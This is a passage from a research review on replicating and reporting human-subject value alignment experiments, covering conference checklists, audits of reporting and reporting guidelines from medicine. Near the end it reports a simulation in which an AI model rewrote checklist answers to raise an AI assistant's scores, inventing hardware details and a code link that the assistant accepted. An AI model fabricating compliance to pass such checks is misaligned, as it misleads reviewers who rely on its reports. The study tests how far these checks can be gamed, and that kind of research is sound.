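A common reference model lets labs compare systems that nobody has tested side by side. Suppose people choose model B over the reference 60% of the time in one lab's study, and model C over the same reference 55% of the time in another's. The odds are 1.50 and 1.22. Dividing the first by the second puts B's odds against C at about 1.23, so people should choose B over C about 55% of the time. If each lab's standard error is 3.6 points, the standard error of this indirect estimate is about 5 points. The estimate assumes that preferences lie on a single scale, which fails if people like B for its caution and C for its warmth. An open-weight model is the obvious choice of reference, since a provider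 may withdraw a closed one.

Shared data need common field names and a fixed version. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) used a particular revision of a public file of 135,634 votes between chatbots' replies, so another team can start from the same votes even if the file later changes. It also lists the rules that cut these to 65,636 votes, such as dropping ties and long conversations. Journals can help by requiring authors to share data. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* found that papers from journals with such a rule were more often reproducible, although those journals may differ in other ways.

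Labs can also agree on a joint protocol before anyone collects data. ReproHum's partners first obtain ethics approval, then fill in a standard datasheet called HEDS and run the experiment exactly as it describes. They all calculate participants' pay the same way. If a detail of the original study is unclear, they ask the coordinators, who choose one solution for every lab repeating that experiment. Labs don't discuss their studies with one another, so that one lab's results can't influence another's. They report the original and new results side by side and list any differences in procedure. An alignment version would need little more than a set of stored replies and a rule for choosing the sample in each country.

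### When every lab shares the flaw

Labs that use the same study design can also repeat its mistakes. Tyner and colleagues warn that an original study and its replication may share a poor measure or a confound, so their results can agree and yet be misinterpreted in both cases. In the invented study, B's replies were a fifth longer than A's. If ten labs showed people the same 20 replies and undecided participants tended to choose the longer one, all ten would find an advantage for B. The pooled interval would be narrow, and readers would have more confidence in the wrong explanation.

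Curated prompts carry a similar risk. Lee found that curated benchmarks, which reduce the variation between prompts, make differences between models easier to detect, partly because they produce larger margins. This helps show which model is better on those prompts. But if every lab adopts the same curated set, the field may overestimate how much better one model is in ordinary use.

The case for standardisation is still strong at this stage, because labs that differ in everything can't learn why their results differ. The best compromise is to vary a few features on purpose. Of ten labs repeating the invented study, five could be randomly assigned to use the original replies and five to use replies of equal length. The question could be split in the same way, with some labs asking which reply people prefer and others asking which fits their values. If B's lead disappeared with replies of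 equal length, the labs would have found the flaw together. ReproHum moved some way in this direction after 2023, when it stopped trying to recover every detail of the original studies, reasoning that a sound result should survive minor differences.

### Replicating the science of human values

Before today's chatbots, Sarma, Hay and Safron called for an organised effort to replicate key findings about human values for the sake of AI safety, in a short proposal titled *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017, revised 2018). They expected future AI systems to infer people's values from behaviour, and thought that a system starting with an accurate picture of those values would need fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes. If psychology and neuroscience supplied that picture, unreliable findings could end up in the AI system's design.

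Replicating everything would cost too much, so Sarma and colleagues proposed concentrating on "linchpin" results, which support a whole body of work. Their main candidates were results about emotion, such as those on whether emotions are largely innate or constructed through social experience. Researchers would nominate studies openly and debate them until they agreed on priorities. Sarma and colleagues also suggested workshops or special journal issues for disputes that are too theoretical for a replication to settle.

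Interest in the underlying theory has outlasted interest in the replication plan. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) restated the case for basing value alignment on neuropsychology, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) discussed it again. Developers, meanwhile, have mostly relied on people's choices between replies. Replication would do better to start with the claim that these choices reflect what people consider important, because far more work now depends on that claim than on any theory of emotion.

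No independent lab appears to have published a repeat of a value alignment experiment with new participants. The closest study is probably *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a preregistered test of whether comparisons between chatbots hold up when an AI judge from a different provider makes them. It replaces the AI judge, not the people, so it can't show whether another group of people would make the same choices.

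The experiment by Teng and colleagues on chatbots and moral judgments would be a good first candidate for replication, because regression to the mean might explain part of its result. A new lab could take acts that a participant had rated equally immoral and randomly assign them to the persuasive or the neutral chatbot. Regression to the mean would then shift both sets of ratings by the same amount on average, and any remaining difference between them would come from the persuasion.

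## What machine learning checklists ask and what they omit

A lab that repeats Teng and colleagues' experiment may well submit the paper to a machine learning conference, whose reporting rules differ from a psychology journal's. Three of the main organisers require a checklist: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Two other large conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), leave more to their reviewers.

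A checklist item can ask authors to disclose a choice or to justify it. For example, a lab discloses its pay by stating that each participant received $3, and justifies it by explaining why $3 is fair for the time and place. Readers need the fact, and for some choices they also need the reason. If a lab writes only that it used ten prompts, readers can't tell whether it calculated that number, ran out of money or guessed.

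| | NeurIPS | ACL | AAAI | ICML and ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | No item | No item | No item | No rule |
| Sampling | No item on participants | Disclose recruitment and "basic demographic and geographic characteristics" | Justify the choice of datasets; no item on participants | No specific rule |
| Construct validity | No item, though claims must match results | No item, though authors discuss the scope of their claims | Justify the choice of metrics | Reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the claims |
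| Effect sizes | Disclose error bars, intervals or tests; no effect size required | Disclose error bars and summary statistics for computational experiments | Disclose variation and use "appropriate statistical tests" | No specific rule |
| Replication | Disclose what others need to reproduce the main results; justify withholding data or code | Disclose instructions, settings and software | Disclose code, data and settings | Both encourage authors to help others reproduce results |

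The empty first row is surprising, because all three checklists already cover a similar problem with models. AAAI asks authors to state how many values they tried for each hyperparameter (a setting researchers choose before training) and how they picked the final one. The ACL asks for the results of such searches, even those the researchers stopped early. NeurIPS authors should disclose whether the project used more computing power than the published experiments, for example on failed attempts. The organisers evidently understand that a hidden search makes the best result look better than it is, but they haven't extended the idea to searches over prompts, survey questions or exclusion rules.

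### NeurIPS

NeurIPS includes a 16-item checklist in its 2026 paper template and rejects papers without it. Authors answer each item with yes, no or N/A and add a sentence or two of explanation. A "no" with a proper reason is generally acceptable, except on the items about whether the claims match the results and whether others could reproduce them. According to the guidance, reviewers will view a "no" on those items unfavorably. Under the general instructions, N/A can mean "not applicable" or "not available", so a lab that had lost its instructions to participants could give the same answer as a lab that had no participants. In the notes on the human-subject items, N/A has only the first meaning.

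Items 14 and 15 cover research with human participants, and both call only for disclosure. Under item 14, authors supply the full instructions, any screenshots and details of pay. This is valuable for alignment research because a reader who sees the exact question can tell whether participants judged values or just picked the reply they liked. Under item 15, authors state the risks to participants, whether they disclosed those risks, and whether an ethics board approved the study. No item covers how many people took part, where the lab recruited them or whom it excluded.

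The rules on pay also conflict. The checklist cites the NeurIPS code of ethics as requiring at least the minimum wage "in the country of the data collector". The code itself, printed in a handbook from NeurIPS (2026), sets the minimum by the region where people do the work. Suppose a lab in a country with a minimum wage of $15 an hour pays $5 to participants in a country where the minimum is $3. The lab meets the code, but it breaks the checklist's version if "data collector" means the lab rather than the worker. Authors would avoid the ambiguity by reporting the hourly rate and both countries.

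The code contains a better rule on sampling than the checklist does. Authors should assess how well a dataset represents its intended population and support any claim of universal representation with evidence. A lab that calls its participants' choices "human values" would have trouble meeting that standard. However, the rule appears under the data heading, and the checklist covers it only through item 9, where authors confirm that they followed the whole code.

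Item 7, on statistics, allows authors to answer "yes" if their main results come with error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. They should also explain how they calculated the error bars, what assumptions they made and which sources of variation the bars cover. The examples of variation all concern the machine learning system: the train/test split, initialization, the random drawing of a parameter, and the overall run. Adding "participants" and "prompts" would be a small edit, and it might help a lab notice that its judgments are clustered by participant and prompt. The item doesn't require an effect size, so authors could answer "yes" after reporting only a p-value.

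NeurIPS gives reviewers fuller guidance in its separate track for evaluations and datasets. It asks them to consider what authors claim their evaluation shows and, for a new dataset, which claims it supports and under what assumptions. The track's contribution types include "Human-Centered and Interaction-Based Evaluation" and one for papers that reproduce or audit evaluations, which would suit a replication of an alignment experiment. The reviewer guidance comes closer to addressing construct validity than any checklist item, but its weakness is that reviewers apply it after data collection has ended.

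Researchers can also avoid the human-subject items by replacing people with AI judges. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) report in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that their training method produces better-aligned replies than standard repeated RLHF. They correctly answered N/A to items 14 and 15 because language models made all the judgments. They also declared the AI judges under item 16, which covers important uses of language models. But no item requires evidence that the AI judges' choices match those of any group of people. A claim about alignment with people needs such evidence even more when no people took part.

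### The ACL's five items on participants

ACL Rolling Review, the submission system shared by the ACL's conferences, has a *Responsible NLP Research checklist* that draws largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist and on two earlier lists about data and reproducibility. It covers annotators and other human participants more thoroughly than the other conference checklists do, in a section that authors complete only if their research used such participants.

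| Item | What authors disclose | What authors justify |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | The full instructions, with screenshots and any warnings about risks | Nothing |
| D2 | How they recruited and paid participants | Whether the pay was adequate for people in that place |
| D3 | Whether and how people consented to the use of their data | Nothing |
| D4 | Whether an ethics board approved the data collection or exempted it | Nothing |
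| D5 | Participants' basic demographics and location | How they classified people, according to the guidance |

ACL Rolling Review describes its questions as "framed in terms of transparency", and only D2 asks for a justification in the question itself. Its guidance says authors should report the amount paid per task, how they estimated the time it would take, and how they decided the wage was fair. Time estimates can be wrong, so McKee's request for the actual average time is a better rule.

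The guidance on D5 mentions the population that the data are "intended to represent", which is the most important fact about an alignment sample. But that sentence is about people who write texts, and it was adapted from an older template for describing language data. A lab could easily report its participants' ages and countries, answer "yes", and never name the population its claim is about. D5 also covers only people who supplied the data, so a lab wouldn't have to describe those who failed its attention check.

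The form has no statistics item for studies of people. Item C3 covers error bars and summary statistics, but it is in a section on computational experiments. A lab that generated 20 replies and then spent its whole budget on participants might reasonably skip that section. If the lab did answer C3, the guidance could mislead it, because one suggested method, the exact Clopper–Pearson interval for a proportion, treats every observation as independent. For the invented study, this method gives about the same interval as the calculation that ignored clustering.

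A careful author might still catch the problem under item A1, on limitations, where the guidance gives independence as an example of an assumption to examine. The NeurIPS limitations item has nearly identical wording. Both help only if the author already suspects that the choices aren't independent.

Readers can now check the answers. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the ACL's conferences publish each completed form with the paper, starting with EMNLP 2025, and a misleading answer can get a submission rejected without review. The forms vary a little between conferences. *Responsible NLP Checklist* (Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues, 2026) is a form completed for a conference of the ACL's European chapter, and in that version D3 itself includes the example of telling participants how the lab would use their data.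 The main ACL conference used only a subset of the form in 2026.

### AAAI, ICML and ICLR

AAAI's checklist has no items on participants, even though AAAI runs a special track on AI alignment. The version that AAAI (2025) issued for its January 2026 conference covers theory, datasets and computational experiments, but not instructions, recruitment, pay, consent or ethics review. An author could complete it for the invented study without revealing that 240 people took part.

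On other matters AAAI asks for more justification than NeurIPS or the ACL. It asks authors to give reasons for choosing each dataset and metric. The item on metrics comes closer to construct validity than anything else in the three checklists, because a lab that uses choice share to measure alignment would have to explain why. But the lab could satisfy the item by writing that choice share is standard in the field, which is true but shows nothing about values. AAAI also asks for analyses to include variation or other information about the distribution, not just an average, which would help readers of an alignment study see how the choices behind a 55% share were distributed.

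AAAI has since tightened its rules on sharing. Its 2026 checklist let authors answer "yes" if they promised to release data and code on publication. For the February 2027 conference, authors must still complete a checklist that reviewers see, but AAAI tells reviewers to ignore such promises and assume that anything missing from the submission won't be released later. The new rule suits alignment experiments because a lab can submit an anonymous file of participants' choices as easily as code.

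ICML's 2026 instructions contain no comparable author checklist. In *Research Ethics*, ICML expects researchers who study people to provide evidence that they followed their institution's ethics approval procedure or qualified for an exemption. ICML leaves everything else to reviewers, who use its review form to judge whether the experiments are well designed and the claims well supported, and who can flag a paper for a separate ethics review. ICML also encourages authors to submit code and considers reproducibility in its decisions.

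ICLR takes a similar approach. Its 2026 author guide encouraged a short statement on reproducibility and, where relevant, another on ethics, but required neither. This approach can in principle elicit more justification than a checklist, because a good reviewer can question any choice, but the result depends on who reviews the paper. A reviewer whose work is training models may never have had to think about attention checks or recruitment, and if the form doesn't mention them, both the reviewer and the author may fail to raise them.

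Organisers have a fair reason to keep checklists short, because most of their papers involve no participants and every extra item takes a little of thousands of authors' time. The ACL already avoids this problem with its conditional section, which authors skip if it doesn't apply. Adding five or six items there would create work only for the labs they apply to.

### Fourteen concerns without an item

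Dhar and colleagues compared the NeurIPS and ACL checklists with four decades of criticism of how researchers evaluate language systems. They sorted the criticisms in 257 papers into 22 concerns and looked for a checklist item on each. The ACL covers eight of the 22 and NeurIPS six. The ACL's eight include all six of NeurIPS's, which leaves 14 concerns that neither covers. Eight of those 14 bear on studies of people:

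| Concern without an item | The question for an alignment experiment |
|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does choosing a reply reflect what people consider important? |
| Gold standard validity | Is there a correct answer for annotators to agree on? |
| Downstream validity | Does the preferred reply serve users better in practice? |
| Relevance of hypothesis | Whose values does the lab mean, and has it defined them? |
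| Experimental design | Do the two systems differ in anything besides the feature under test? |
| Parameters of statistical tests | Was the sample large enough, and how did the lab set its threshold? |
| Data sensitivity | Would other prompts give another result? |
| Random or adversarial data | Are the prompts typical, or did the lab choose them to be difficult? |

The other six mainly concern benchmarks, automatic scoring and linguistic theory.

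The totals of eight and six overstate coverage for studies of people, because Dhar and colleagues counted a concern as covered if an item addressed any component of it. They list human evaluation as covered by both checklists because of the items on instructions, recruitment and pay. But their description of that concern includes evaluators' expertise and biases, the choice of rating scale, and rankings that change when researchers repeat the evaluation. A lab can publish its instructions and hourly rate without addressing any of these. The checklists also cover the reliability of statistical tests only in part. Both have an item on error bars, but much of the criticism is about tests that wrongly assume independence or ignore multiple comparisons.

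Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, Dhar and colleagues define contamination as evaluation data entering a model's training, but they credit the ACL with covering it because ACL guidance discourages tuning on the test set. They acknowledge that their categories are subjective and that they examined only two checklists. Counting differently might change the totals by one or two, but neither checklist has an item on construct validity or statistical power.

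Recent research may not fill these gaps either. Dhar and colleagues found no papers from 2022 to 2024 on the parameters of statistical tests, such as power and sample size, although earlier papers had raised them. They collected only 80 papers from those three years and don't claim to be exhaustive, so they may have missed some. Still, a student who learned evaluation from the recent literature and the checklists could easily never come across power analysis.

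### Four specialised instruments

Researchers have written more detailed instruments for particular kinds of study, and alignment labs can borrow from each of them.

REFORMS (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2024) is a 32-item checklist for scientists who use machine learning to support claims about the world, such as which patients will fall ill. Much of it guards against data leakage, where information from the test data gets into training and makes a model look more accurate than it is. The items on sampling are the most useful for alignment researchers. Authors must name the population their claim is about, state where the data came from, justify treating the data as representative of that population, and say where they don't expect the finding to hold. An alignment lab that followed REFORMS would therefore have to defend a claim about "human values" in a way that no conference checklist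 requires. It could still leave out what participants saw, how the lab assigned them to conditions and whether they consented, because REFORMS is written for studies whose data already exist.

The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), which ReproHum's labs fill in before repeating an experiment, fits the invented study most closely. Belz and Thomson released version 3.0 in 2024. It records how people evaluated a language system's output, in enough detail for others to compare or repeat the evaluation. Researchers enter the number and type of evaluators, how they recruited and trained them, the definition of each quality being judged, and the exact question. They also say whether they preregistered the design, how they determined effect sizes and significance, and how well evaluators agreed with one another and with themselves when they repeated a judgment. HEDS covers preregistration and repeated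 judgments, which the conference checklists omit.

HEDS also has gaps for research on values. It asks for a definition of "fits my values" but not for evidence that people's answers reflect their values. Because it treats participants as judges of text, it has no obvious place to record their value profiles or changes in their views after a conversation. A lab also needs another instrument, such as GUIDE-LLM, to record the exact model version and system prompt.

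*Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for studies in which people take the same test as a model. Developers use these baselines to support claims that a model matches or exceeds human performance, and such claims are weak if the baseline comes from a few colleagues who rushed through the test. The checklist covers a baseline's design, recruitment, testing, analysis and documentation. It suits alignment experiments that give people and models the same questionnaire, such as *Knowing But Not Doing*. However, in a baseline study a higher score is usually better, while a values questionnaire has no top score. An alignment lab therefore also has to report which people the model should resemble and why it chose them. It should report how much those people differ too, because a model that matches the average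 of a divided group could match nobody in it.

STREAM (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for developers' reports on new models. Its first version covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers describe how they built and scored each test, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, and how the results shaped their conclusions about risk. Value alignment studies could use a similar account of how results were applied, since developers often cite preference results without explaining what decision they informed. But STREAM concentrates on tests of the model itself, and it states that AI evaluation lacks established standards for human uplift studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has since proposed some, but these concentrate on people's performance. A lab studying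 whether a chatbot changed people's values would still have to explain how it measured a value and why a change in the score was more than a change of mood.

### The invented study under the NeurIPS checklist

Suppose the invented lab submits its study to NeurIPS with the claim that tuning on stated values made model B better aligned. It reports the 55% share with an interval of 53% to 57%, and drops the promise in its preregistration to call the result a preference. It answers the items honestly, as it understands them:

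| NeurIPS item | The lab's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Claims match results | Yes. People chose B more often, and the interval excludes 50%. |
| 2. Limitations | Yes. All participants came from one online platform. |
| 4. Others can reproduce the results | Yes. The appendix gives the model version, settings and prompts. |
| 5. Open data and code | No. Participants did not consent to public release of their data. |
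| 6. Experimental details | Yes. The appendix describes how we tuned B. |
| 7. Statistical significance | Yes. We report a 95% interval for a proportion. |
| 14. Instructions and pay | Yes. We include screenshots and the hourly rate. |
| 15. Risks and ethics review | Yes. The board approved the study as low-risk. |

Reviewers would have no reason to object to the form. The "no" on item 5 comes with a sensible explanation, and NeurIPS doesn't reject papers just for withholding code unless the code is central to the contribution. Several serious weaknesses would nevertheless remain:

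| Weakness | Would the checklist expose it? |
|---|---|
| The lab asked which reply people preferred, then claimed better alignment | Yes, if a reviewer compares the screenshots under item 14 with the claim under item 1 |
| The interval ignores clustering by person and prompt | Only if a reviewer works it out from the design |
| The study had a 29% chance of detecting a true share of 55% | No |
| 70% of participants were under 35, and older people preferred A | No |
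| Including the 60 excluded people would cut B's share to 52% | No |
| B's replies were a fifth longer than A's | No, unless the lab publishes the replies |
| The lab's plan promised a more modest claim | No |
| The provider will shut the model down on 15 January 2027 | Not directly, because item 4 doesn't ask how long others will be able to use it |

The checklist is most effective against the first weakness, which is also the most basic. Item 14 requires the full instructions, so the lab must disclose the wording of its question, and a reviewer can see without any statistics that "Which reply do you prefer?" isn't a question about values. AAAI's 2026 checklist would not have required the lab to show the question.

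Readers would learn a little more from the ACL's form. Under D5, the lab would report its participants' ages, so readers could see that most were young, but not that the older ones chose differently. Under HEDS, the lab would disclose its preregistration, where readers could find the promise it had dropped.

The checklist fails most clearly on item 7. The lab appears to have found a clear winner, and because it has an interval and knows how it calculated it, it can answer "yes" in good faith. A second lab that allowed for variation among people and prompts would also answer "yes", but its interval would be 48% to 62%, which is too wide to tell the models apart.

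## Whether checklists improve reporting

A lab can answer "yes" to every relevant item on the NeurIPS checklist and still leave out what readers need. Checklists might still improve the average paper, if only by reminding authors of details they would otherwise forget. Four audits give some idea of how much authors disclose. McKee, and separately Mei and colleagues, counted the papers that reported particular details. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, counted individual annotation tasks instead and followed the trend over eight years. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, studied completed checklists.

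| Audit | Material | Who read it |
|---|---|---|
| McKee | 838 papers with new human data, out of 9,556 at AAAI (2021 to 2023) and NeurIPS (2021 and 2022) | A language model, with spot checks |
| Mei and colleagues | 284 papers on longer generated texts, from ACL conferences in 2024 and 2025 | Five people |
| Kunilovskaya and colleagues | 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers, from ACL conferences and a journal, 2018 to 2025 | A language model, tested against human coding of 72 other tasks |
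| Jinnath and Zhao | 73,922 answers on 3,214 forms from EMNLP 2025, one of the ACL's conferences | Software and a language model, with a hand check of 71 forms |

### What papers leave out

Mei and colleagues looked for 20 details about each paper's human evaluation. The median paper gave seven, and none gave all 20. Nearly all papers (98%) named the qualities that people judged, and 77% gave the number of annotators. Only about half included guidelines for the annotators, 29% mentioned pay, 11% mentioned ethics review, 9% reported any statistical metrics, and none used a power analysis.

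The median of seven details out of 20 understates how well papers reported, because the coders counted a detail as missing even when it didn't apply. Mei and colleagues expect 15 or 16 of the details to apply to most studies, so the median paper gave a little under half of those. But the coders also gave credit for any information, however vague.

The coding was not very reliable. In a check of only five papers, the three assistants matched the lead authors' answers to yes-or-no questions 81% of the time (a kappa of 0.51). Mei and colleagues give different figures for the same check, 73% and 0.54, in a sample paragraph they wrote for other authors to imitate. Errors of this size could noticeably shift a rate near 50%, but they are unlikely to explain why so few papers reported statistics.

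The audits differ widely on how often researchers report pay. McKee found that 25% of papers did so and Mei and colleagues found 29%, while Kunilovskaya and colleagues' figures for 2022 to 2025 imply 63% of tasks. Much of the gap probably comes from how the audits selected papers and counted pay. Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation", which favours papers that make annotation prominent. They also counted unpaid work as reported pay, and instructed their model to infer that work was unpaid whenever authors had annotated their own data. Only 32% of tasks had a specific amount reported, which is close to the other two audits' figures.

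McKee's figures might seem to show that checklists improve reporting, because NeurIPS had checklist items on ethics review, consent and pay in both years he studied, while AAAI's recent checklist has none on participants.

| Detail reported | NeurIPS | AAAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | 53.6% | 9.9% |
| Consent | 43.8% | 2.6% |
| Pay | 33.6% | 19.5% |

However, the gap is much smaller for pay than for ethics review or consent, even though the NeurIPS checklist covered all three. The two conferences also attract different authors and studies, which could explain some or all of the difference. McKee removed some papers that the language model had wrongly flagged as involving participants, but he didn't measure how often it missed a statement about consent or pay.

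### The ACL checklist and the trend around 2022

The ACL introduced its Responsible NLP checklist in 2022. To see whether reporting changed, Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of applicable details that the paper reported. They then ran an interrupted time series, which fits one line to the years before an event and another to the years after it:

score = β₀ + β₁t + β₂P + β₃(t × P)

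If t is the number of years since 2022 and P is 0 before 2022 and 1 from then on, β₁ is the yearly rise before the checklist, β₂ is any sudden jump in 2022, and β₃ is the change in the yearly rise afterwards. Extending the pre-2022 trend line estimates what would have happened without the checklist.

Reporting scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, made a modest jump in 2022, and then rose more slowly than before. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. Some details were reported much more often after the checklist was introduced than before. For example, the share of tasks with usable guidelines rose from 20.1% to 39.8%, and the share with no information on pay fell from 62.5% to 36.7%. But reporting was already improving before the checklist, so these differences don't measure its effect alone.

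The analysis can't show whether the checklist caused any of this, because the extended line may be wrong. In an invented example, scores rise from 40% in 2018 to 52% in 2021, or four points a year. Extending that line gives 68% for 2025. If the actual score is 60%, the checklist appears to have lowered it by eight points. But if scores would have levelled off at 54% without the checklist, it raised the score by six points.

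Some conferences already used checklists before 2022. In 2021, the ACL's North American conference required a reproducibility checklist and answers to ethics questions, and NeurIPS introduced its own checklist. ACL conferences then adopted the new form at different times. Kunilovskaya and colleagues had only four years of data on each side of 2022 and no comparison group of similar conferences without a checklist.

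Their scores also depend partly on who the annotators were. Under their coding rules, any task with expert annotators automatically counts as reporting the annotators' education. The share of tasks with experts rose by 18 percentage points between the two periods, which could account for most of the 25-point rise in reported education.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that the changing mix of studies can't fully explain the slowdown. Studies that evaluate models' outputs became more common after 2022, and they report less than studies that build datasets. But scores levelled off in both groups at about the same time.

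A conference could get much clearer evidence on whether checklists improve reporting by adding new items to the form for a random half of its submissions and comparing the reporting in the two groups of papers.

### What authors write on the forms

Jinnath and Zhao judged authors' explanations for answering "no" by their length. Of 2,074 such answers in the main conference, 44.9% had no explanation or one of ten words or fewer. The 213 explanations left blank are clear failures. The other 721 were brief, but brevity is weak evidence of bad faith, because "No ethics board reviewed this study" gives readers the key fact in six words. Jinnath and Zhao's own example of an explanation, "The artifacts are used with their original license", has eight words and would fail their test.

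Contradictory answers are better evidence of carelessness. On 281 of the 1,809 forms from the main conference (15.5%), authors answered "no" to a general question and "yes" to another that depends on it. The paper's abstract gives 6% for all forms, which can't be right, because the rate for the remaining papers was even higher, at 18.1%. In the section on human participants, 77 of the main conference's forms (4.3%) had a contradiction.

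Jinnath and Zhao also conclude that authors neglect the items on annotators, because "yes" was more than 3.5 times rarer on those items than on the rest of the form. This conclusion doesn't follow, because they count "N/A" as a failure to comply and many papers have no annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues drew a random sample of 3,000 papers from ACL venues and found human annotation they could analyse in 1,085 (36%).

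If that share also held at EMNLP 2025, no more than about 36% of authors could correctly answer "yes" to these items. If 20% did so on one item, that rate would look low beside the rate for an item that applies to everyone, but it would mean that about 56% of authors with annotators had complied. A fair rate would include only authors who said they had used annotators or other participants, and anyone can calculate it because the forms are public.

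### Alignment studies in these audits

All four audits cover language or machine learning papers in general, and no published audit appears to cover value alignment studies alone. Mei and colleagues' sample includes 26 papers on safety and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards), but they don't give separate results for them. Smart and colleagues' review focused on alignment papers, but it examined how the papers treated values rather than how they reported experiments.

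Alignment researchers who trained in psychology may report more than the average author in these audits. But experiments in which people choose between two models' replies are model evaluations, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues found weaker reporting in that type of study. An audit of alignment studies would have to check whether the researchers' training or the type of study matters more.

### What CONSORT changed in medicine

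A 2012 Cochrane review by Turner, Shamseer and colleagues combined 50 evaluations of CONSORT covering 16,604 trials. Trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT were better reported than trials in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was in allocation concealment, which means hiding the next assignment from the staff who enrol patients. In endorsing journals, 45% of trials described it adequately, compared with 22% elsewhere.

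More than half of the trials in journals that endorse CONSORT still did not report a basic safeguard against bias. The evidence for CONSORT's effect is also weaker than the number of trials suggests, because journals chose whether to endorse it and few evaluations adjusted for other differences between journals. Endorsing journals may, for example, attract more careful authors.

Enforcing reporting guidelines seems to matter more than endorsing them. In *Effect of editors' implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts in high impact medical journals* (2012), Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues analysed 955 abstracts from five journals. At the two journals whose editors enforced the guidelines for abstracts, authors immediately began to report about 1.5 more of nine often neglected items per abstract. The other three journals had no such increase. Like the ACL analysis, this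 study was an interrupted time series, but it had a comparison group in those three journals, which the ACL analysis lacks.

Asking authors to complete a form may achieve little by itself. Hair, Macleod and Sena tested this in a 2019 trial at the journal *PLOS ONE*, using ARRIVE, a checklist for animal research. The journal requested the checklist for a random half of 1,689 manuscripts. No paper in either group met every requirement, and reporting improved on only one item, about how researchers housed and cared for the animals. Conference checklists are similar, because authors complete them and, as Mei and colleagues point out, reviewers rarely check the answers.

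### Getting somebody to check

Enforcement therefore has the best evidence behind it, and conferences could manage it for human-subject studies. If 36% of EMNLP 2025's 3,214 papers involved annotators, staff would have about 1,160 papers to check. At ten minutes each, checking whether they report their question, sample size, exclusions, pay and ethics review would take roughly 190 hours. Conferences could make acceptance conditional on authors adding what is missing.

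Publishing the forms takes less work, but it relies on readers to notice problems. Researchers publishing at EMNLP apparently knew that their answers would become public, and many still left boxes empty or contradicted themselves. Publicity may still have improved the answers, since nobody has compared these forms with earlier private ones. Publishing the forms did allow Jinnath and Zhao to do their audit.

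Software can catch some errors before submission. Jinnath and Zhao suggest that the form should disable dependent questions after a "no" to the general question and reject empty explanations, and both suggestions are sensible. Their proposal for a minimum word count is worse, because authors would pad their answers. Separate boxes for the number of participants, the hourly pay and the ethics approval number would give readers more information in fewer words.

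An AI model can also compare the form with the paper. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a GPT-4 assistant offered to authors before the NeurIPS 2024 deadline. It gave feedback on each of the 15 checklist items then in use. Volunteers made 234 submissions to it. Of the 63 people who answered the follow-up survey, about 70% found the assistant useful and about 70% planned to change their paper or form.

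These figures don't show that the papers improved. Most users didn't answer the survey, and there was no comparison group. Authors submitted 40 papers twice and rewrote at least one explanation in 39 of them. More than half of the rewritten explanations at least doubled in length, but a longer explanation doesn't necessarily mean a better paper.

Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 called the assistant inaccurate and 14 called it too strict. It marked at least eight of the 15 answers as needing improvement for every author, so its warnings did little to identify which papers had serious gaps. In one case, it treated a discussion of "interpretability" as a sign that the study had human subjects. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4 and would probably make fewer mistakes of this sort.

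Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether authors could cheat if reviewers relied on the assistant. A second AI model used the assistant's feedback to rewrite the explanations over three rounds, while the papers stayed the same. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 items. The second model invented a description of the computer hardware and a link to code, and the assistant accepted both. This was a simulation, and they don't report any real author doing this. A better model might detect that the paper never mentions the hardware, but no model can verify from the text alone that an ethics board approved a study. AI checks are therefore more useful for finding gaps than for certifying that a paper complies.

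Reviewers trained in human studies can find problems that no form covers, such as a question that doesn't match the claim. In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (2007), Cobo and colleagues randomly assigned manuscripts at a Spanish medical journal to different kinds of review. Adding a statistician improved the final papers, while suggesting a reporting checklist to the usual reviewers had no clear effect. The trial analysed only 115 papers, none of them about AI, but its results are still a good reason for conferences to send alignment experiments to at least one reviewer who has run studies with people.

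### Objections from authors and companies

Authors already face long forms and strict page limits. Five people who commented on the NeurIPS assistant said they had no room for the changes it suggested. But most of the missing details are short. Mei and colleagues described the essentials of their study in one paragraph, and instructions and screenshots can go in an appendix. A lab that has preregistered its study can copy much of the rest from its plan.

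Some evidence supports the complaint that authors just tick boxes. Jinnath and Zhao describe an earlier study by Magnusson and colleagues of 10,405 submissions, in which some authors gave the same answer to every item. Papers with more "yes" answers also had higher acceptance rates. This may be because better papers can truthfully answer "yes" more often, but authors who notice the pattern still have a reason to tick "yes". These problems are a reason to change the form. An author can tick "yes" to a question about exclusions without thinking, but has to look up the answer if the form requires the number of people excluded and the reason.

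Speed is a more serious concern in AI than in medicine, because a model may be out of date before a careful report appears. Mei and colleagues accept that teams revising a model quickly may put speed before thorough documentation. That is reasonable for internal tests, but other people have to interpret a published result. The question, recruitment method and exclusion rules often stay the same from one model to the next, so after the first report the lab mainly has to update the model version, dates, replies and results.

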